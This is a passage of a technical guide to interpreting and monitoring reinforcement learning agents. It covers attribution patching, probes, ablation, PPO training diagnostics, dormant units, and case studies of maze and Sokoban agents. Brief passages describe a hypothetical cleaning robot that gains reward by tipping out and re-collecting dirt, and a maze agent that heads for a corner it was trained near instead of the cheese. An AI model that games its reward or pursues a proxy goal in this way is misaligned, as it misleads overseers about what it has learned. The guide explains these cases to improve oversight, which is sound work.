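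Such a result can still be valid. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes in behaviour that the experiment does not detect. They stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made. As a precaution, experimenters can compare the altered state with states recorded during normal running. Nadaf's library measures how far the altered activations lie from the usual ones, allowing for how the units normally vary together, and flags distant states that also have a large effect on the output.

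### Gradient-based attribution

Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching without running the network once per component. The gradient ∂M/∂a says how fast the output changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass computes it for every activation at once. Multiplying it by the planned change gives

Δ ≈ (∂M/∂a) × (a′ − a)

This estimate is exact if the output is a linear function of the activation, and approximate otherwise. Removing channel A above lowers the logit for "left" by 1. Before the removal, the probability of "left" rises by 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105 per unit of logit, so the estimated effect is −0.105. The true effect is 0.731 − 0.881 = −0.150. The estimate is 30% too small because the probability curve gets steeper as the logit falls.

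Simple attribution gives every activation a score of zero if the chosen output is the KL divergence from the original policy. This divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient with respect to every activation is zero there. Using the difference between two logits, or the log-probability of the chosen action, avoids this problem.

Early tests gave mixed results. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found that attribution did significantly better than the other approximations they tried. They identified two ways it misses important components. An attention layer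 may be saturated, so that a tiny change has no effect while a large one would, or positive and negative effects may nearly cancel in the gradient. Their remedy includes a check for components that are still missed, which patches random groups of those estimated to be unimportant and uses the results to set a limit on how large a missed effect could be.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, made a broader comparison across fourteen combinations of language model and task. For the five components with the largest measured effects in each combination, the average error of the plain gradient estimate ran from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects.

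They also tested a correction that accounts for curvature. In the channel A example, the correction adds another −0.040, which brings the estimate to −0.145, close to the true −0.150. In a deep network most of the curvature comes from later layers, so the correction needs a second backward pass through them. For large changes, they divide the path into several smaller steps and correct each one.

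| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, supplying a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supplying a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, supplying a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction often helps a great deal, but in the third row a single step made the estimate worse, and in the fourth even five steps barely helped. Errors in the estimate can also change which components are shortlisted. One attention head in GPT-2 (a head is one of several parts that work in parallel in an attention layer) ranked 7th by measured effect, but 27th by the gradient estimate and 12th after the correction.

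Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many of the estimates' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons, drawn evenly from those with large and small estimates, and shift the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the sample's median error. They use the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of a 9-billion-weight model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

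An even simpler method ignores the layers in between. A reward model's final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, so one can calculate each layer's contribution by multiplying what it adds to the stream by the final weights. Nadaf compared these contributions with patching on two reward models and found average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03. In one example, the last feed-forward layer contributed most to the score (5.6 points), but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first feed-forward layer changed the score by 30 points. The test used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations mean little. The two methods disagree because the last layer adds directly to the score, while every later layer depends on the first. A large patching effect in the first layer therefore doesn't show that the model judges answers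 there.

All of these comparisons used language models or reward models, and the error rates may differ in a convolutional agent that plays games. The studies of attribution patching also treat the results of patching as correct, although patching has errors of its own. Networks built so that the correct answers are known allow a stricter check.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Ablation and attribution measure a component's influence but don't identify what it represents. To find that out, researchers often train a probe on the recorded activations, which takes little compute. However, a flexible probe may learn to compute a property that the layer itself doesn't represent.

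A control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. Suppose a robot works in twenty rooms, and a probe on one layer predicts with 95% accuracy on new frames whether the current room has a carpet. The engineer then labels each room "red" or "blue" by tossing a coin and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. The coin tosses played no part in the network's training, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each room and memorising its label. If it scores 92%, the original 95% is little evidence that the layer represents carpets. If it scores 55%, carpets are much easier to decode from the layer than an arbitrary fact about the rooms. Labelling each frame at random would not work as a control, because no probe could predict those labels on new frames better than chance.

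A second comparison, useful for agents with image inputs, is to train the same probe on the raw pixels or on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does equally well there, training the agent did not make the information any easier to read. Even a probe that passes both tests may have found information that the agent doesn't use, as with the unit that tracked the room's brightness.

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for directions in a layer without labels. It approximates the layer's activations h as

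h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a learned direction, each f says how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training reduces the difference between h and this sum while keeping most of the f values at zero. In one common version, only a fixed number of the largest ones survive.

The engineer can then ablate a feature by subtracting f × d, its activity times its direction, from the layer. If a feature has an activity of 0.5 and its direction raises the logit for "left" by 2 per unit of activity, removing it lowers that logit by 1, the same effect as removing channel A. When the layer feeds a linear output directly, as in a reward model, multiplying d by the output weights gives the effect per unit of activity without running the network.

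Sparse autoencoders are slow to train. Nadaf puts the training time for one layer of an 8-billion-weight reward model at 8 to 24 hours, compared with about 10 seconds to calculate every layer's direct contribution to the score of one pair of answers. The sum also only approximates h, and the missing part may be what made the agent turn. One way to check is to run the agent with the approximation in place of the real layer and measure the KL divergence and the return. If the agent plays much worse, the list of features is incomplete, even if their names seem sensible.

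### Damaging a control agent

The methods above were mostly developed in research on image classifiers and language models. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) made an early attempt to apply ablation to reinforcement learning. They trained the same kind of agent on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart and keeping it upright, swinging up a pendulum with no cart, and balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart. The network that chose the actions had 400 units in its first layer and 300 in its second, and trained for 800,000 steps on each task.

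Meyes and colleagues damaged one layer at a time by holding a block of neighbouring units at zero for a whole episode. They used blocks covering from 5% to 90% of a layer and moved each block along the layer in steps of 10 units. For example, a block of 120 units in the first layer gave 29 different ablations. The undamaged agents had returns of 886.4, −275.87 and 1000 on the three tasks. Meyes and colleagues rescaled the returns so that these became 1 and the lowest return in each task became 0.

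| Task | Damage to the first layer | Damage to the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance, with cart | Return fell slowly as damage grew | Return fell sharply even with little damage |
| Swing up, no cart | Return fell slowly as damage grew | Little loss with up to a third of the units removed |
| Balance only, with cart | Generally no loss with up to half removed | Return fell sharply even with little damage |

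They suggest that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart, since damaging each layer hurts performance on the tasks that need that skill. The results fit this interpretation, but one agent for each of three tasks is little evidence, and they say it is unclear whether the results apply to other networks.

The effect of an ablation depended on which units were removed as well as how many. In the cart swing-up task, removing most blocks of 5% of the first layer made little difference, but removing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail. Some ablations increased the return, which suggests that certain units were interfering with others. These results are a reason not to record a fixed fraction of each layer's units chosen at random, since the agent could do without half a layer in one task but not without certain blocks of twenty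 units in another.

One limitation of this design is that it used only zero ablation. Zero is a normal output for a single ReLU unit, but 120 neighbouring units may never all be zero at once. Neighbouring units in these layers also have no special relationship, so each block is an arbitrary group, and two units that compensate for each other's loss may never fall in the same block. The plotted distributions of returns show how the result varied with the position of the block, not how much it would vary if the same damaged agent repeated the task.

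### From one action to a whole episode

Meyes and colleagues also compared the activations of intact and damaged agents over time. In one failed episode of the cart swing-up, the activations differed slightly from the first movements onward. They diverged completely while the agent was trying to steady the pole, and it dropped the pole soon afterwards. Small differences can grow because each action affects what the agent observes next.

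Suppose an ablation gives the agent a 1% chance of slipping at each step of a 100-step episode, with each step worth 1 point. If the agent recovers at once and loses only that step's point, the expected return falls from 100 to 99. If a single slip drops the pole for good, the agent earns the point at step t only if it has not slipped yet, which has probability 0.99ᵗ, so the expected return over all 100 steps falls to about 63. The effect on each action is the same in both cases, but the loss of return is about 37 times as large in the second.

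KL divergences also add up over an episode. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities. The environment's probabilities are the same for both agents and cancel in the comparison, so the divergence between whole episodes is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the intact agent's episodes. If removing channel A produces a divergence of 0.067 nats at each of 100 steps, the total is 6.7 nats. A typical episode of the intact agent is then roughly 800 times as probable under its own policy as under the policy without channel A. The divergence measures how differently the two agents behave, but not which one performs better.

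To find the effect on return, the engineer has to let both agents act repeatedly in the environment. She runs n episodes with the intact network and n with the altered one, and calculates the mean returns R₁ and R₂ and the standard deviations s₁ and s₂. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the loss is

(R₁ − R₂) ± 1.96 √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Suppose the mean is 880 without the ablation and 844 with it, and both standard deviations are 100. With 50 episodes each, the drop is 36 ± 39, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 200 each, it is 36 ± 20, so the ablation clearly lowers the mean.

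Starting both agents from the same states with the same random seeds can save many episodes. The engineer then calculates the interval from the differences in return within each pair. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.8, 50 pairs narrow the interval from ±39 to about ±18. The benefit shrinks if the two agents soon end up in very different situations. When returns are very uneven, for instance because the agent either succeeds completely or fails at once, repeatedly resampling the recorded episodes (a bootstrap) usually gives a more reliable interval than the formula.

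These confidence intervals, such as those for Michaud and colleagues' grid world, reflect only the finite number of evaluation episodes. They don't show whether a second agent, trained the same way from different starting weights, would depend on the same channels. To find that out, the engineer needs several trained agents. She also needs to allow for the number of tests, because if she checks 128 channels that have no effect, about six will still appear to matter at the 95% level.

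How long the ablation lasts also matters. Removing a channel for the whole episode measures how much the agent depends on it in general. To explain one wrong turn, an investigator would remove the channel only at that step, restore it for the rest of the episode, and compare the result with the original run. Both experiments need a simulator or an environment where failure is harmless, so a care robot could not be tested this way around residents.

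Rollouts take too much compute for a first search. Testing every convolutional channel of the small Atari agent with 200 episodes each would take 25,600 episodes, while a gradient estimate needs one backward pass per frame. It makes more sense to shortlist channels by gradient, patch the shortlist and a random sample of the other channels, and then run rollouts only on the channels where patching confirms an effect.

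## What should be recorded while the network is still learning?

The tests described so far measure a channel's importance for one fixed set of weights. During training the weights change thousands of times, and in reinforcement learning the data change too, because the agent's actions determine what it sees next. A list of important channels that was right at one checkpoint can therefore be wrong at the next.

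### Moving weights and moving data

A unit's measured importance can change during training even if its own weights don't. When an agent is first learning to balance a pole, most of its observations show the pole falling, so a unit that responds to steep tilts is often active, and removing it changes many actions. Once the agent can keep the pole upright, it rarely sees a steep tilt. An engineer who measures importance then will find that removing the unit has little effect and may leave it out of the log, although the agent may still need it when someone bumps the cart.

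To separate the two kinds of change, the engineer can keep a fixed set of frames and run every checkpoint on it. Suppose a game-playing agent has a channel that responds to nearby enemies, and its average activation rises from 2.0 to 6.0 between two checkpoints. Running both sets of weights on both sets of frames might give:

| | Frames from the earlier agent | Frames from the later agent |
|---|---|---|
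| Earlier weights | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Later weights | 2.2 | 6.0 |

Most of the rise comes from the frames, because the later agent reaches parts of the game with more enemies. The channel itself has barely changed. A log of activations during play would contain only the 2.0 and the 6.0. However, the fixed set of frames comes from a beginner's games and may never show the situations that matter to a skilled agent, so the engineer needs to add new frames from time to time and keep the old ones.

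The policy can also change faster than its score suggests. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. In a typical such agent playing Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states even though the score had stopped improving, so a flat score is poor evidence that the policy has settled. The figures don't carry over to agents that adjust probabilities gradually, because the agents studied switch actions whenever two close estimates swap places.

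### What PPO already computes

The cheapest things to record are the numbers that the training code computes anyway. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is a popular example. The agent plays for a while with a fixed policy. The algorithm then goes over the resulting batch of data several times and updates the weights after each small portion. By the later passes, the policy differs from the one that collected the data, and PPO measures the difference for each action with a probability ratio:

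r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

Here π_old(a|s) is the probability that the agent gave action a in state s when it acted, and π_new(a|s) is the probability it would give now. With A for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose an action's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, so r is 1.3. If the advantage is 0.5, the two terms are 0.65 and 0.60. PPO uses the 0.60, which no longer depends on r, so this sample stops pushing the probability up. If the advantage is −0.5, the terms are −0.65 and −0.60, and PPO uses the −0.65. The sample then keeps pushing the probability back down, as it should.

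Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores on seven simulated robot tasks so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with a clipping range of ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the updates.

An engineer can record at least eight quantities from this process at almost no cost:

| Quantity | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by component | One part of the reward improves at the expense of another | The agent exploits a badly designed component |
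| Return | The agent loses a skill | The agent earns reward in an unintended way |
| Advantage | A few samples dominate the update | The reward itself is wrong |
| Value error | The value estimate cannot keep up with the policy | The agent fails in a predictable way |
| Policy entropy | The agent stops exploring too early | The agent acts at random in the same way everywhere |
| KL divergence from the previous policy | An update changes the policy too much on average | An update transforms the policy in a few states |
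| Share of clipped updates | Many probabilities move past the limit | A few move far past it |
| Gradient norm | Updates explode or die away | Opposing gradients cancel |

Return is the number people watch most, but it can rise whether the network is learning the intended behaviour or an exploit. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point per gram of dirt it collects and loses 0.1 for every bump. If it learns to tip out its bin and collect the same dirt again, its return rises, its bumps may fall, and the other quantities may all look normal. Recording each component of the reward separately helps a little, because the dirt component will soon exceed the amount of dirt in the room. To be sure which behaviour the robot has learned, the engineer has to record something that the reward leaves out, such as how much dirt remains on the floor.

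Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If every action in a batch turned out almost equally well, advantages of ±0.001 become ±1 and the update amplifies noise, so the log should include the advantages from before rescaling. The value error tends to grow with the returns, even if the predictions are proportionally as good, so it helps to divide it by the variance of the returns. A low value error isn't always a good sign, because an agent that always earns 0 and always predicts 0 has no value error.

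An average over states can also hide large changes in a few of them. An average KL divergence of 0.02 over 1,000 states could mean a change of 0.02 in each state, or a change of 1 in 20 states and none in the rest. The average also usually covers only states in the current batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies the changes that an update causes in states outside the batch, which are convenient to measure on the fixed set of frames. Recording the average and the largest values on both the batch and the fixed set would catch most of these cases.

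### When the usual numbers look normal

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it reaches its limits. Updates from other samples can still push the ratio past them, and this becomes likely when the network represents different states in nearly the same way.

*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) analyses an extreme case in which only one unit of the last hidden layer still works. Suppose that unit outputs 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and that each of two actions starts with a probability of 0.5 in both states. Updates on x raise the first action's probability there to 0.6, where the ratio r reaches 1.2 and clipping stops the updates. Because the weights are the same and the unit's output is twice as large in y, the action's probability there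 has by then risen to 0.69, a ratio of 1.38. Even if clipping had already stopped the updates on y, the updates on x would have kept raising the probability in y.

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and several simulated robots, with five random seeds per setting. They measured the feature rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. The policy network's rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot set-ups. In three of the games, performance eventually collapsed as well. Making more passes over each batch often caused the collapse to happen sooner, but it also happened without extra passes in long enough runs.

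Several of the usual measurements would mislead an engineer during such a collapse. Entropy was high, which normally suggests that the agent is still exploring, but the agent was giving nearly uniform probabilities in every state. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of how much the policy varies between states. For example, entropy is 0.69 both for an agent that chooses evenly between left and right in every state and for one that chooses evenly between left and right in some states and between up and down in others. The ratios were also extreme around the collapse, but they returned to within the limits afterwards because the collapsed network hardly changed. A low share of clipped updates can therefore occur whether the agent is stable or has collapsed.

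Before the policy collapsed, the policy network's rank fell and its pre-activations, the values in the last hidden layer before the nonlinearity, grew steadily. The overall size of the activations was less useful because it could stay stable while more and more units died. In one of the games, the value network's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so the value estimates would not have given a warning. The networks were small and had no memory or normalisation layers, so the same warning signs may not appear in other designs. Rank and pre-activation size can each be measured from one batch at a time, which takes little enough computation to do regularly.

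### Dormant units

A simpler internal measure counts the units that have gone quiet. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each unit the score

s = mean |h| of the unit / average of mean |h| over all units in the layer

where h is the activation and the means are over a set of inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. In a layer of four units with mean activations of 4, 3, 0.98 and 0.02, the layer average is 2, and the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01. With τ = 0.025, only the last unit is dormant.

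Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily while agents learned Atari games. When they trained an image classifier, the share fell if the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. When they trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games, the share still rose unless they replaced the changing value targets with fixed ones. They concluded that the changing targets were the main cause and that the changing observations contributed little. Dormant units usually stayed dormant, and removing them did not hurt the agent's score.

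Units that score below the threshold are still worth logging, because an average score gives little information about rare events. Suppose a unit outputs 10 in one frame in 10,000, when a child runs in front of the robot, and 0 otherwise. Its mean activation is 0.001. If the layer average is 0.5, the unit's score is 0.002, well below the threshold, yet it may be the unit an investigator most needs.

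Sokar and colleagues also proposed recycling dormant units by giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. This improved the agents' scores, but a unit may have nothing in common with what it was before the reset, so a log of single units needs to include the time of every reset.

More recently, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that activations are often the wrong thing to measure. Many newer agents add several branches together, rescale activations with normalisation layers, or use nonlinearities for which an output near zero does not mean that a unit is inactive. Liu and colleagues keep the form of the score but replace the activation with the gradient of the training loss with respect to it, so a unit scores low if training has almost stopped changing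 it. In simple ReLU networks, a completely silent unit scores zero on both measures. In a more complex agent that controls a simulated dog, resetting units with low activations also reset many that were still learning. Resetting units with low gradients worked better, and removing those units did less harm than removing units with low activations. Most of these comparisons used only three or four seeds.

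A small gradient, however, may mean that a unit can no longer learn or that it has nothing left to learn from the current data. *PRIME* (2026) describes a stricter test, under which a unit is reset only if both its activations and its gradients are near zero. It also cites evidence that PPO is as prone as other algorithms to losing its ability to learn, and that several remedies developed for those algorithms fail on PPO. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reported that existing repair methods worked better in teams of agents when the units to repair were chosen by a measure other than dormancy.

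Dormancy is only one of the ways a network can lose its ability to learn (loss of plasticity). *SingularClip* (2026) lists two others: conflicts between the gradients of old and new tasks, and growth of the weights. In networks where normalisation cancels the scale of the weights, doubling every weight halves the gradients, so learning slows even if every unit stays active. The size of the weights is therefore worth recording, which takes one number per layer. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks both dormancy and the gradient norm, and found that in large networks dormancy rose in the value network while the gradient norm collapsed late in training.

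Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such numbers. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats them as correlates of the ability to learn, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that methods which reset units do not explain why the ability disappears. Moalla and colleagues used a more direct test, training a copy of a checkpoint for a fixed time on an arbitrary new target and recording the remaining error. If the error is higher for later checkpoints, the network has lost capacity. The test requires extra training, so it suits occasional checkpoints better than every update.

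### What the agent attends to

Dormancy and rank indicate whether a network can still learn, but not what it has learned. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) tracked what an agent had learned by measuring which objects on the screen influenced its choices. "Attention" here means an object's share of that influence, not attention layers. Earlier studies mostly compared heat maps by eye, using fewer than a dozen samples from a whole training run.

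One study used three versions of Pong: the ordinary game, one with a second ball that earned no points, and one in which both balls earned points. To measure attention, the researchers ran the network on 150 labelled frames and divided its output score among the units of the last hidden layer according to their contributions. They kept the units that accounted for 90% of the total, traced each one's activation back to the pixels in the same way, and added up the results for each ball, paddle and displayed score.

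Across 50 trained agents per version, attention mostly followed the reward. Agents in the second version attended more to the ball that earned points, but never learned to ignore the other one completely. To test whether attention affected behaviour, Beylier and colleagues sent both balls towards the agent at once, on 100 different paths, too far apart for it to hit both. The agents tended to hit the ball that had received more attention, and second-version agents still sometimes went for the worthless one. During training, attention to the agent's own paddle appeared late, at about the time the score improved. This timing is approximate because the researchers picked out the periods of improvement by hand.

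It is easy to leave a variable off the list. In the third version, an engineer who labelled only balls and paddles would have missed that the displayed score also influenced which ball the agents chose. Some agents mostly hit the first ball until their own score approached 40, one point short of the end of the game, and then tended to switch to the second.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to four algorithms and several Atari games. The researchers measured attention on the same labelled frames throughout training, so any change had to come from the weights. In Breakout, attention moved towards the ball and paddle before the score noticeably rose. PPO and a related algorithm ended up with about 20% of their attention on the bricks, while two value-based algorithms had about 60%, although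 one of these scored as well as PPO. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the PPO agents and those trained with the related algorithm were hardly affected, but the value-based agents failed almost completely at some stages of training, a weakness that the return had not revealed.

For Breakout, such a profile takes only four numbers per checkpoint, compared with tens of thousands of activations per frame. But someone has to label the objects first, and quantities such as speed or distance are hard to label. Beylier, Selder and colleagues acknowledge that attention alone can't establish that the policy uses a feature, so they paired it with tests of behaviour.

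### Layers that serve both the policy and the value estimate

In many agents, the policy and the value estimate share all but their last layers. Training adjusts the shared weights to improve both, but a given unit may mainly serve one of them.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective. The value of the state also depends on how many parts are left, since each correct decision earns a reward. A probe on a shared layer might therefore find the number of remaining parts, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the agent uses this number to decide whether to reject a part.

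The table compares PPO agents trained on a set of games with generated levels, once with a shared network and once with separate ones. It shows how the estimated amount of information in the last layer changed relative to the shared network.

| Information about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
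| Which action the agent took between two states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states follow each other | −96% | +324% |

The value network kept far more information about the particular level and about how states follow one another. When a unit in a shared layer tracks either of these, a likely reason is that it helps estimate value.

If the last shared layer feeds both outputs directly, the engineer can read each unit's role from its outgoing weights. A unit with a weight of 3 to the value estimate and equal weights to every action affects only the value estimate, like channel B above. For earlier layers, she needs to measure the effect on each output separately.

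The gradient of each loss also needs its own record. Suppose the policy loss has a gradient of 0.6 with respect to some unit and the value loss has one of −0.5. The total is only 0.1, so the unit looks almost idle even though the two losses push it in opposite directions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if one loss dominates, the shared layers may suit value prediction but not the choice of actions, or the value estimate may become inaccurate and destabilise training.

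Whether sharing helps depends on the task. Moalla and colleagues found that it reduced the risk of collapse in two games with frequent rewards but was harmful in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. When they hid 90% of the rewards in one of the first two games, sharing became harmful there too. Separate networks are easier to interpret, and some tools already label them separately. The activation recorder described in *Recording activations*, part of the documentation for the PPO library nnx-ppo, stores the two branches under "action" and "value".

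### How often to save a checkpoint

An engineer can date a change in the network only to the interval between two checkpoints. Suppose eight copies of the small Atari agent each play 128 steps between rounds of updates, which makes 1,024 steps per round. A run of 10 million steps has about 9,800 rounds. The agent's 1.1 million weights take up 4.4 megabytes, so the options are:

| Save every | Checkpoints | Storage | A change can be dated to within |
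|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9,766 | 43 GB | 1,024 steps |
| 100 rounds | 98 | 0.4 GB | 102,400 steps |
| 1,000 rounds | 10 | 0.04 GB | about 1 million steps |

Saving every round is practical for an agent this small. It may not be for a much larger network, and the spacing then depends on what the engineer wants to find. At the middle setting, a behaviour that appears for 50,000 steps and then vanishes has only about a 49% chance of appearing in a checkpoint. To show that attention moved to the ball before the score rose, she needs at least one checkpoint between the two events.

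Another approach is to save checkpoints at wide, regular intervals and also keep the last twenty rounds in a temporary store. If the return, entropy, KL divergence or feature rank changes sharply, the program saves those twenty permanently, so the record includes the period before the alarm. A slow decline may never trigger it, which is why the regular checkpoints are still necessary. The eight PPO quantities take up so little space that the program can record them every round in any case, and they help the engineer decide which checkpoints to examine. (Checkpoints can also help her recover some of the data that nobody recorded.)

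Even when checkpoints are closely spaced, churn can make the preferred action in a state change at one checkpoint and change back at the next. Before deciding when a change occurred, the engineer should check that it persists over several checkpoints and, ideally, across many similar states.

A researcher comparing checkpoints needs to be sure she is looking at the same layer each time. In nnx-ppo, layers in a sequence are named by number, and inserting a layer shifts the numbers of those after it. If someone modifies the network halfway through a project, "layer 2" may refer to different layers in the old and new logs, so each checkpoint should include a description of its network.

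## Which variables turned out to matter in game-playing agents?

Researchers have worked out what particular channels do in a few game-playing agents, and have tested their answers by changing those channels. The best-documented cases are an agent that solves mazes, two agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and two chess programs. The researchers could often guess beforehand what a network would need to represent, but they had to search for where it did so. Some of the variables that determined the agents' behaviour were ones nobody had anticipated.

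### The maze agent

Mini and colleagues studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. At each step, the agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. Another team had trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

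In all of those mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 block at the top right. An agent that headed for the top right would have finished at or near the cheese, so the reward did little to favor the intended goal over that one. The two goals conflict only when the cheese is somewhere else. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them.

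The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the decision square or from the corner. A statistical model using three such distances predicted the agent's choice in 82% of mazes. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after the model accounted for the number of steps. If the agent's only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, straight-line distance wouldn't affect its choice, because it can't walk through walls.

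To find out how the network represents the cheese, the researchers picked a layer about halfway through, with 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. They found its 11 goal-tracking channels by moving the cheese and looking for active spots that moved with it.

They then replaced the activations of those 11 channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels carry something else as well.

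A second test covered every open square of 30 mazes. The action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% when the second maze had its cheese in a random place and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made little difference for those. Even allowing for large changes at a few squares, the channels look less important in this test than in the first.

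In one experiment, the researchers changed only one of 32,768 activations. They set an activation at a chosen position in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to 5.5, and the agent often went towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step on the shortest path to each target square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.65 when they edited channel 55 and 0.70 when they edited all 11. If every step had those probabilities, the agent would walk straight to a target ten steps away about 1% and 3% of the time, respectively, though it could still arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner, and real cheese attracted the agent more reliably than any of the edits did.

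The 11 channels also concern only the cheese, which is one of the agent's two goals. To study the other goal, the top-right corner, Mini and colleagues recorded a whole layer's activations in a maze and again in a version with an open path to the extreme top right, then subtracted one set from the other. Adding this difference to the layer drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting a similar difference for the cheese made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

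Recording only the 11 channels would have been of little use to an investigator asking why the agent ignored the cheese. Those channels mostly show where the cheese is, which is already visible in the image. To find out what settled the choice between the cheese and the corner, she would need a recording of at least the whole layer at each decision square. She would also need a record of where the cheese was during training, which is not a variable in the network.

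### Planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls and floor. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agents in both studies use a network design called DRC, which has three recurrent layers of 32 channels each. Every channel is a grid with the same layout as the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure, so it must have learned any planning it does.

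Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, chose two variables to look for before they examined the network. For each square, these were the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each variable could be one of the four directions or "never". Probes trained to predict these variables from a layer's 32 activations at a square did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the activations at the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores its plans for a square mostly at that square.

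For the causal test, the researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each level with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent itself in one set and for a box in the other. The agent normally chooses the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move to the activations at that route's starting square. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

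| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls varied widely between random directions, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the probes' directions clearly did more than disturb the network, especially in the third layer.

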